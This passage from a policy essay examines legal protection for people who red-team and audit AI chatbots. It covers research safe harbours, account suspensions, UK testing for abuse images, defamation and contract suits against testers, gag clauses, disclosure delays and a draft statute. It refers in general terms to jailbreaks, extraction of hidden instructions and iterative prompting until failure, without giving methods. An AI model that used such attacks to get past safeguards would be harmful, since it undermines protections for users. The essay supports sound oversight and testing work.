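The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that had supported the request, welcomed the Office's reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* analyses that reasoning. "Partial win" seems fair, because a tester who was sued could cite the Office's view, but a judge wouldn't have to follow it, and the Office called parts of the evidence thin. The Office suggested that Congress might want to act and invited researchers to try again if they could show that section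 1201 was hindering their work. The next round is due to end in 2027.

### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

Because the main obstacles are private rules, Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make two promises. Together these would form a research safe harbour.

The legal promise is that the developer won't sue a good-faith researcher who follows its policy for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, give up any claim under section 1201 and waive the terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the work was done in good faith. The developer couldn't be the only judge of good faith.

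The technical promise covers researchers' accounts, because a company can end a study without suing if it locks the tester out. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these accounts. It would offer an independent review of research proposals, hear appeals against suspensions and restore accounts it had closed unfairly. It couldn't restrict research merely because the results might embarrass it.

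In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid disrupting the service. A researcher who came across other people's private data would have to stop, report it and delete any copies.

The proposal goes well beyond security, covering every kind of output that a developer's usage policy forbids. In early 2024, none of the seven companies that Longpre and colleagues examined offered all of the proposed protections.

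| Company, early 2024 | Promise not to sue | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave reasons for blocking a user | Allowed appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic safety research, with unclear limits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, with the company as sole judge | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only, with the company as sole judge | No | No | No |
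| Cohere | Allowed attacks on its models if testers reported harmful results, but made no formal promise | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI added academic safety research to its policy after reading a draft of the proposal, so public pressure can evidently improve these policies. Meta's entry matters less than it seems, because researchers could download its Llama 2 model and test it on their own computers without an account that Meta could close.

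### What developers promise now

Some developers now invite a wider range of reports. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which rewards people who report serious risks of abuse or harm, even if these aren't security flaws. Google's bounty for AI products, launched in October 2025, was narrower. It excluded jailbreaks and harmful content, which Google asked users to report through the feedback button in each product.

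A bounty is a poor substitute for a right to audit, because the company decides which faults it wants to hear about and pays only for reports of faults. An auditor also needs to measure how often the chatbot gets the dose right.

HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, announced a more general promise in January, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It builds partly on the Justice Department's policy, as CyberScoop reports. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. The safe harbour covers tests of unintended outputs and attempts to get past safeguards. HackerOne has a separate safe harbour for conventional security work, and organisations can adopt either or both.

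According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page, an organisation can't decide on its own that a researcher acted in bad faith, and it can't withdraw the protection afterwards. This fixes the main weakness in Anthropic's and Meta's 2024 policies. But if the two sides disagree, they are supposed to consult best practice, and no arbitrator makes the final decision.

HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but each organisation has to opt in to the AI version. Opting in doesn't change which products a programme covers, so a developer could display the badge and still leave out its consumer chatbot. The promise mainly covers legal action, so a tester would need a separate assurance that their account will stay open.

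The EU's code of practice deals with both problems. Developers that sign it promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing the findings. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

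This is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it appears to protect only evaluators whom the developer has accepted under the code. The code also concerns large-scale "systemic" risks. It probably doesn't protect a consumer charity that opens an ordinary account to ask about ibuprofen.

A law could protect testers whom no developer has accepted. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) observed that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had not yet done the same for AI safety researchers. Belgium in 2023 and Portugal in 2025 passed laws protecting good-faith security researchers, and a law is harder to withdraw than a prosecutors' policy. Both laws are about security vulnerabilities, so testing for bad medical advice would probably fall outside them too. A legislature could borrow their conditions and extend the definition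 of a flaw to harmful answers. It would also have to address account bans, because testers need access to the model as well as immunity from prosecution.

### Testing for images of child abuse

No developer can promise immunity when possessing the output is a crime. The AI Security Institute explains that British law has banned the creation and possession of child sexual abuse material in all contexts. Developers and child protection charities therefore couldn't test directly whether a model would produce it, and most companies relied on indirect, imperfect methods.

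Reports of AI-generated abuse material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, rose from 199 to 426 in a year, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers give legal protection to people who test for such material. Ministers can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences, including possessing indecent images of children and sharing intimate images without consent. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaking them a crime punishable by a fine, and allow ministers to suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They can also charge testers for the cost of running the scheme.

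The UK government wants to leave the details to regulations because the technology changes quickly, according to its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). The power to make these regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but a tester has no defence until the regulations are in force and ministers have authorised that tester.

The AI Security Institute expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities. A short list makes sense for this material because an impostor could do terrible harm and few organisations need to run the tests. But it also lets ministers turn away a competent tester, so the same approach would be a bad way to regulate checks of the medical advice that AI models give.

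American testers face a similar problem, because possessing such images is a federal crime and the Justice Department's 2022 policy covers only the hacking law. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidelines for this kind of testing and, where appropriate, create safe harbours, which may require legislation.

### Keeping bad actors out

The main objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would use it. Someone trying to get instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and a developer that had promised not to close researchers' accounts might hesitate to act.

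Longpre and colleagues argue that legal protection would depend on what people do, regardless of who they claim to be. Anyone who used a jailbreak to hurt someone, or published a dangerous method without warning the developer, would lose it, so criminals would face the same legal threat as before. This test works in lawsuits, because courts judge conduct long after the event, but a developer has only hours to decide what to do about a suspicious account.

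| Method | Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering research in advance | Developer, if it flags the account | Quickly separates most researchers from other users | The developer learns who is testing it |
| Independent review of applications | A university or another trusted body | The developer can't favour friendly researchers | Slow, and may exclude people without connections |
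| Judging conduct afterwards | A court or an appeals reviewer | Open to anyone | The harm may be done, or the account closed, before anyone decides |

Registration could reduce the number of flagged accounts a developer has to examine closely. Suppose a developer's filters flag 10,000 accounts a month for apparent jailbreaks, and 100 of them belong to real researchers. If 90 of the researchers have registered, along with 30 impostors, the developer has 120 accounts to examine closely. It can ask the universities named on the registration forms whether they know the registrants, which should expose most of the impostors. The ten researchers who didn't register would have to appeal.

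Longpre and colleagues combine the methods roughly as follows. When the developer flags a registered account, it checks whether the tester belongs to a recognised institution, has asked questions that match the research plan and has followed the disclosure rules. If the developer still suspends the account, the tester can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who decides within a set time, such as 30 days. A 30-day appeal could take up a third of the time available to a charity that tests every three months, so it would be better to keep the account open during the appeal unless the tester has asked for something dangerous.

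Independent review has a precedent in social media, where the University of Michigan has acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits could approve AI researchers in the same way and take responsibility for any misuse by the people they approve. But if developers chose only a few partners, they could keep out their critics. Someone like Southen, an artist who has no university affiliation, might also struggle to qualify.

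Registering accounts with the developer can undermine an audit, because the developer can give those accounts a safer chatbot. The auditor could instead register with a university or an overseer, which would keep the form sealed and show it to the developer only if the developer suspended the account. The developer would then learn of the test, so the auditor would need other accounts to finish the round.

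Nobody has much evidence on how often impostors would try this, and Longpre and colleagues say the trade-offs need more empirical study. In the meantime, the checks could depend on how dangerous the answers would be. Independent review in advance is reasonable for someone who wants to ask about biological weapons, but excessive for the ibuprofen test, because an impostor would learn only what is already printed on the label.

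## Legal protection for publishing results

A developer that couldn't prevent a test can still sue over the report. A consumer charity with an ordinary account has agreed only to the developer's standard terms, so its main legal risk is getting a fact wrong. An auditor who has read internal documents has usually promised to keep them confidential, and can be sued for publishing accurate information from them.

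| Legal claim | Does the report have to be wrong? | Charity with an ordinary account | Auditor under contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation or product disparagement | Yes | The main risk | A smaller risk, because the developer has usually checked the draft |
| Breach of contract | No | Only the standard terms apply | The main risk |
| Misuse of trade secrets | No | Low, if it only asks the chatbot ordinary questions | High, if it publishes what it read inside the company |
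| Negligence towards people who relied on the report | Yes | Possible after a recommendation | Possible after a clean report |

### Mistakes in a product test

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Product disparagement is a false statement that costs a seller money by misdescribing its product. Both apply to statements of fact, not opinions. "We wouldn't use this chatbot for a sick child" is an opinion, but "12 of 1,000 answers exceeded the label dose" is a statement of fact, so the charity has to get it right.

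In 1970, *Consumer Reports* reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and wrote that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". The sound actually wandered along the wall between the speakers. Bose sued for product disparagement. The trial judge decided that the magazine had published the statement knowing it was false, or with reckless disregard for whether it was true. American lawyers call this "actual malice", but it doesn't require spite. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of U.S., Inc.*, the damages were $115,296.

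The appeals court reversed the judgment against the magazine, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984), 14 years after the review. The reviewer's explanation at trial, that "about the room" meant "along the wall", wasn't believable, but it didn't prove that the reviewer had noticed the mistake before publication. Proof that a statement is false is therefore not enough to show actual malice, and appeals judges have to examine the evidence of malice for themselves.

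Under this rule, a charity that made honest mistakes in marking a few ibuprofen answers would win, but one that knew its marking was faulty and published anyway could lose. The rule isn't completely secure, because Bose hadn't contested the actual malice standard on appeal and the Supreme Court therefore didn't have to decide whether it applies to product disparagement. Most lower courts have applied the standard or assumed that it applies, but one legal group has argued that a company should only have to prove carelessness (Tannenbaum, 2003, *‘Actual malice’ and product disparagement*).

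Suzuki's case against the same publisher is a better warning for people who test AI. In 1988, *Consumer Reports* wrote that a small Suzuki off-roader tipped over too easily. Suzuki claimed that the testers had changed the course after the car got through the original one safely. An appeals court ruled that a jury should hear this evidence, and the two sides settled in 2004 without any payment. Red teamers routinely change their questions until something fails. This is a good way to find faults, but the report has to disclose it, because a chatbot that recommends an overdose on the 400th attempt to trick it is much safer than one that does so when a parent first asks.

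German courts give testers a good deal of freedom but expect more care. The leading case, described by the industry federation BDI, began when a manufacturer of ski bindings sued Stiftung Warentest over a report published in 1969. The standard that German courts now apply has several parts:

- Neutrality. The charity would have no stake in any of the chatbots and would test them all under the same conditions.
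- Competence. People who understand children's doses would write the questions and mark the answers.
- A real effort to be accurate. The charity would check surprising results before publishing them.
- A defensible method and defensible conclusions. Another expert might have chosen different questions, as long as the charity's choice was reasonable.

Even an experienced tester can publish a flawed result. In 2020, Stiftung Warentest rated a smoke detector made by Pyrexx "poor". It withdrew the rating years later because unsuitable test conditions had put the product at a disadvantage. In 2026, a Frankfurt appeal court held the foundation liable in principle, according to Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026). BDI had earlier noted that no court had ever issued a final order requiring the foundation to pay damages.

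Under the Bose rule, Pyrexx would have had to show that the testers knew about the problem or ignored serious doubts. This American rule makes it much safer to publish, but companies have to bear the harm from honest mistakes. OpenAI could survive an unfair rating and has plenty of ways to answer it, but a start-up with one product might not survive.

### Lawsuits over true findings

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, published research on hate speech on the social network X. In 2023 X sued, claiming that CCDH had broken X's terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and that the research had cost X millions of dollars in advertising. A company that sues for breach of its terms rather than for defamation, as X did, doesn't have to prove that anything in the research is false.

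Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," Breyer wrote in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024). X appealed. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) supports CCDH, arguing that courts shouldn't enforce terms of service to shut down public-interest research. The appeals court heard the case on 30 September 2026 and has yet to rule, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information. Judges' questions don't always predict their decision, but if the court rules for CCDH on those grounds, a developer would find it much harder to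 claim damages for lost sales from a charity that had broken the developer's rules by automating its ibuprofen questions.

CCDH won quickly at first because California has a law against "strategic lawsuits against public participation", or SLAPPs, which companies or powerful people bring to silence critics. If the defendant shows that the suit is about speech on a public issue, the company must show early on that it has a reasonable case. Otherwise, the court dismisses the suit and orders the company to pay the defendant's legal fees. The Cyberlaw Clinic (2024), which filed a brief in the case, reports that Breyer treated CCDH's newsgathering, as well as its writing, as protected activity. This matters to testers because their newsgathering consists of asking a chatbot questions.

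Media Matters, another nonprofit, has had a much harder time with X. After it reported that companies' advertisements were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts, Elon Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", according to ACLU-DC's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). In its complaint, X didn't deny that the advertisements had appeared there, but alleged that Media Matters had followed a peculiar mix of accounts and refreshed the page until they did, then presented the result as normal. Suzuki made a similar complaint about the changed course, and a developer could say the same about red teaming.

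X filed that suit in Texas, where federal courts don't apply the state's anti-SLAPP law. The judge refused to dismiss it (Law & Crime, *'Sufficient allegations'*). In April 2026, a judge ordered Media Matters to hand over lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). X is also suing in Ireland. A California judge had blocked that case, but an appeals court lifted the block in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to object (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

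A lawsuit can ruin a small publisher even if the publisher would eventually win. At the $600 an hour assumed in the charity's budget, a case that took its lawyers 2,000 hours would cost $1.2 million, nearly half of what the charity spends in a year. Most American states have some kind of anti-SLAPP law, but there is no federal one, so a company can look for a court without that protection. A 2010 federal law stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American standards of free speech. The European Union gave its members until May 2026 to let judges dismiss clearly unfounded SLAPPs early, but the rules cover only cross-border cases.

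### Licences that forbid publishing benchmarks

Some companies try to stop bad results from being published at all. In the early 1980s, David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then banned customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, and other database companies copied the ban, which became known as the "DeWitt clause". Researchers got around it by calling the products "System A" or "DBMS X". That may be good enough for a paper about database design, but parents can't act on a warning that a chatbot gives dangerous advice unless they know which chatbot it is.

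The antivirus company Network Associates went further and told customers not to publish reviews without its consent. A New York court stopped it in 2003, after the state's attorney general sued. But the court objected that the wording was deceptive, so a clearly written ban might have survived. Databricks, a data company, dropped its own DeWitt clause in 2021. Amazon's cloud terms have been more reasonable, letting customers publish benchmarks if they disclose everything needed to repeat them and let Amazon test their products in return. An AI developer could fairly ask auditors to meet the first condition.

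The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids some of these bans. It protects a customer's "performance assessment" of a product against a standard contract that the customer had no real chance to negotiate, and the Federal Trade Commission and state officials can enforce it. A benchmark seems to fit that phrase very well, but the Act protects only individuals who are parties to the contract. A pharmacist who pays for a personal account and publishes the chatbot's answers is probably covered, but a charity that opens the account in its own name or a company that licenses a database probably isn't.

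The Act may not cover free accounts, because it applies to contracts that a company uses when selling or leasing something. It also wouldn't have helped CCDH much, since X complained about how CCDH had collected the posts. The Act excludes contracts with independent contractors, so it doesn't protect a hired auditor.

### What an auditor signs away

A confidentiality agreement typically defines what is secret, limits what the auditor may do with that information and sets how long the restrictions last. It may also give the developer a right to comment on the draft report or, more restrictively, to redact parts of it. A right to approve the report amounts to a veto, because the developer can withhold approval indefinitely.

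Free-speech law offers little help to an auditor who publishes a finding after promising not to. In a similar case in 1991, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't excuse newspapers that had promised a source anonymity and then printed the name, even though what they printed was true.

Trade secret law adds to the risk. Under US federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. An ordinary answer about ibuprofen isn't a trade secret, since the chatbot gives it to anybody who asks. Hidden instructions are a harder case. In 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a rival for allegedly tricking its chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions. The developer's complaint logs and unpublished test results could easily be trade secrets. The auditor may reveal them in confidence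 to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but this exception doesn't cover publishing them.

The contract therefore has to settle the terms of publication before the auditor sees anything. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the report should state what the audit excluded and why, including any refusal of access. If the company writes the public summary, the auditor should confirm that it is fair. This confirmation works as a safeguard only if the auditor can also say publicly that a summary is unfair.

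Congress has already banned gag clauses in health insurance. Since the end of 2020, American health plans may not sign contracts that stop them from disclosing what particular hospitals and doctors charge or how good their care is. Each plan must confirm every year that it has no such clause. AI developers could likewise confirm each year that their contracts with auditors contain no gag clauses.

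### When people rely on a clean report

A developer may sue an auditor for criticising its chatbot, and people may sue an auditor whose mistaken approval reassured them.

American courts have usually limited this second kind of claim when only money is at stake. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on accounts that an audit firm had carelessly approved. New York's highest court decided that the lender could sue for fraud but not for negligence, because almost anyone might read an auditor's report and the claims could be endless. Many states now also allow negligence claims by a limited group of people who the auditor knew would rely on the report.

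Courts can be less protective when someone gets hurt. In 1969, a California appeals court let a shopper who had slipped in a new pair of shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because the shoes carried the magazine's seal of approval. An auditor that puts its seal on a medical chatbot might face a similar claim from the parents of a child who took too much ibuprofen on its advice. The auditor's contract with the developer can limit what the two owe each other, but it doesn't bind the parents, who never signed it.

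Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who are much poorer than developers, could face damages far larger than their fees. Auditors might then refuse to audit the most dangerous systems. They might also fear being sued by a developer whose share price fell after an honest report.

### What to hold back, and for how long

Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers disagree about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts that caused a failure. Some researchers share sensitive findings only with people they know well, so others can't check the work and the public may hear about a problem late or never.

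Computer security researchers have had longer to develop customs for publishing their findings. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to the company first and publishes after an agreed delay. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles such reports, normally waits 45 days before publishing. Google's Project Zero gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw, and usually another 30 for customers to install the fix. If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, the company has seven days to fix it.

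Such long delays suit security flaws but not the ibuprofen fault, because parents can protect themselves by checking the label as soon as they hear about the fault. If 1% of answers recommend an overdose and parents ask 100,000 dosing questions a day, a 90-day wait means about 90,000 additional dangerous answers. A seven-day wait means about 7,000, but it gives the developer time to point out mistakes in the test.

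| Finding | Publish | Hold back | Suggested delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot recommends overdoses | Failure rate, model version and examples | Questions reserved for the next round | 7 days |
| The chatbot reveals other customers' medical records | The type of flaw, once fixed or at the deadline | Customers' data permanently; the method until then | Up to 90 days, or 7 if criminals are using it |
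| A jailbreak produces instructions for a biological weapon | That the safeguards failed, and how much effort it took | The prompts and the instructions | 30 days for the conclusion; no fixed date for the details |
| An internal document contradicts the developer's safety claim | That the claim is wrong, and the kind of evidence | Trade secrets in the document | Time to check facts and settle redactions |

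The weapons method needs an open-ended delay because it may work on other companies' models too. If people have already downloaded one of those models, nobody can repair every copy. Someone should still review the delay every year or so, since the method may stop working or become common knowledge.

Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disputes over redaction until an official standard-setting body exists, and they don't want these disputes to delay the audit. An arbitrator could compare the disputed passage with the developer's reasons for redacting it while the auditor published everything else. When the passage concerns weapons, a government specialist may be the only person able to judge whether a detail is dangerous. That specialist could decide whether to publish the detail, but shouldn't be able to suppress the conclusion that the safeguards failed.

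### Provisions for a publication safe harbour

A law protecting publication could be fairly short. The periods below are suggestions, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

1. Who is covered. Anyone who tests or audits a deployed model from a large frontier developer and publishes the findings in good faith, along with the people who help them. Nobody needs the developer's approval or a licence.

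2. Duties of care. The publisher must state the model version, the dates, the number of attempts, how it marked the answers, any limits on its access and who paid. A person who knows the subject must check the results, and the publisher must keep its records for three years.

3. Notice. The publisher must send the developer its findings seven days before publication. It must wait up to 30 days if a finding shows how to cause mass harm, and up to 90 days for a security flaw, or seven if criminals are already using it. It must publish or link to the developer's reply.

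4. Redaction. The publisher must leave out personal data and dangerous instructions. A developer may also ask a contracted auditor to leave out trade secrets. Nobody may redact the conclusion or hide the fact that something is missing. An independent arbitrator settles disputes within 14 days.

5. Gag clauses. A contract term is void if it forbids publication under these rules, requires the developer's approval or makes the publisher pay for business lost because of a true finding. This applies to individuals and organisations, and to negotiated contracts as well as standard ones.

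6. No retaliation. A developer may not close accounts, reduce access, withhold fees or cancel other work because of a finding. If it does any of these within six months of publication, it must prove that it had another reason.

7. Early dismissal and costs. A publisher that is sued first shows that it met the duties of care and notice. The developer must then produce evidence of a knowing or reckless falsehood before it can demand documents. If it can't, the court dismisses the case and the developer pays the publisher's legal costs.

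8. Limits. The protection doesn't cover a publisher that knew a finding was false, ignored serious doubts about it, concealed attempts that would change its meaning or refused to correct a proven error promptly. It doesn't reduce any claim by a person whom the model injured, whether against the developer or the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues likewise want protection to depend on meeting set conditions, which a court could check afterwards. Restricting the law to large frontier developers deals with part of the Pyrexx problem, since a start-up could still sue a careless tester under the ordinary rules. The developers it covers would have to tolerate some honest mistakes and rely on prompt corrections.

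### An invented dispute

Suppose the charity puts 1,000 dosing questions to a chatbot and marks 12 answers as overdoses. It sends the 12 answers to the developer, which shows that two of them were about a twelve-year-old who could safely take the higher dose. The charity corrects the total to ten, or 1%. The developer also calls the answers confidential and asks the charity to wait 90 days before publishing. The charity refuses, since any customer could have received the same answers and publishing them helps no attacker. It publishes the results after seven days, with the developer's reply.

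Two days later, the developer closes the charity's accounts and sues for $30 million in lost sales, arguing that the charity broke the terms of service by automating its questions. The gag-clause provision bars the developer from recovering sales lost because of a true finding, so the court dismisses that claim and orders the developer to pay the charity's legal costs. The developer could still claim the cost of the automated questions, but the charity has already paid for them. The developer must also reopen the accounts unless it can prove that it closed them for a reason other than the report.

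If a reader then found another wrongly marked answer, the charity would correct the total to nine and keep its protection. But if the charity had asked 20,000 questions and reported only the worst 1,000, the developer could sue, because the 1% figure would be badly misleading even if every answer it printed was real.

### The liability gap

The safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues want should not leave a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the scope of the audit. Lawmakers could easily create this gap by accident if one law protected every auditor who acts in good faith and another shielded every developer that passes an audit. Suppose an auditor acting in good faith carelessly approves a chatbot, which then recommends an overdose to a child. Both the auditor and the developer would be protected, so the parents would have nobody to sue.

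The provisions above avoid this because they block claims over criticism but still allow claims by injured people. They also give auditors a reason to be strict, since they protect an honest but harsh report but not a careless clean one. That partly offsets the commercial pressure to please the developer, though auditors may respond by putting so many warnings in their clean reports that parents can't tell what the auditor thinks.

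Damages can be far larger than the auditor's fee. A legislature could cap what an auditor owes for ordinary carelessness, but not for recklessness. If the cap were ten times the fee, an auditor paid $400,000 would need $4 million of insurance. If injuries came to $20 million, the developer would remain liable for all of it and could recover up to $4 million from the auditor. But if the developer went bankrupt and paid nothing, claimants would be left $16 million short. A cap would therefore be safe for claimants only if the developer had to carry enough insurance to pay them.

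Developers can adopt most of this without a law. They could drop approval rights from their contracts with auditors and extend any promise not to retaliate against testers so that it covers publication. Such a promise would have protected the charity in this dispute, though the developer could withdraw it for future tests.
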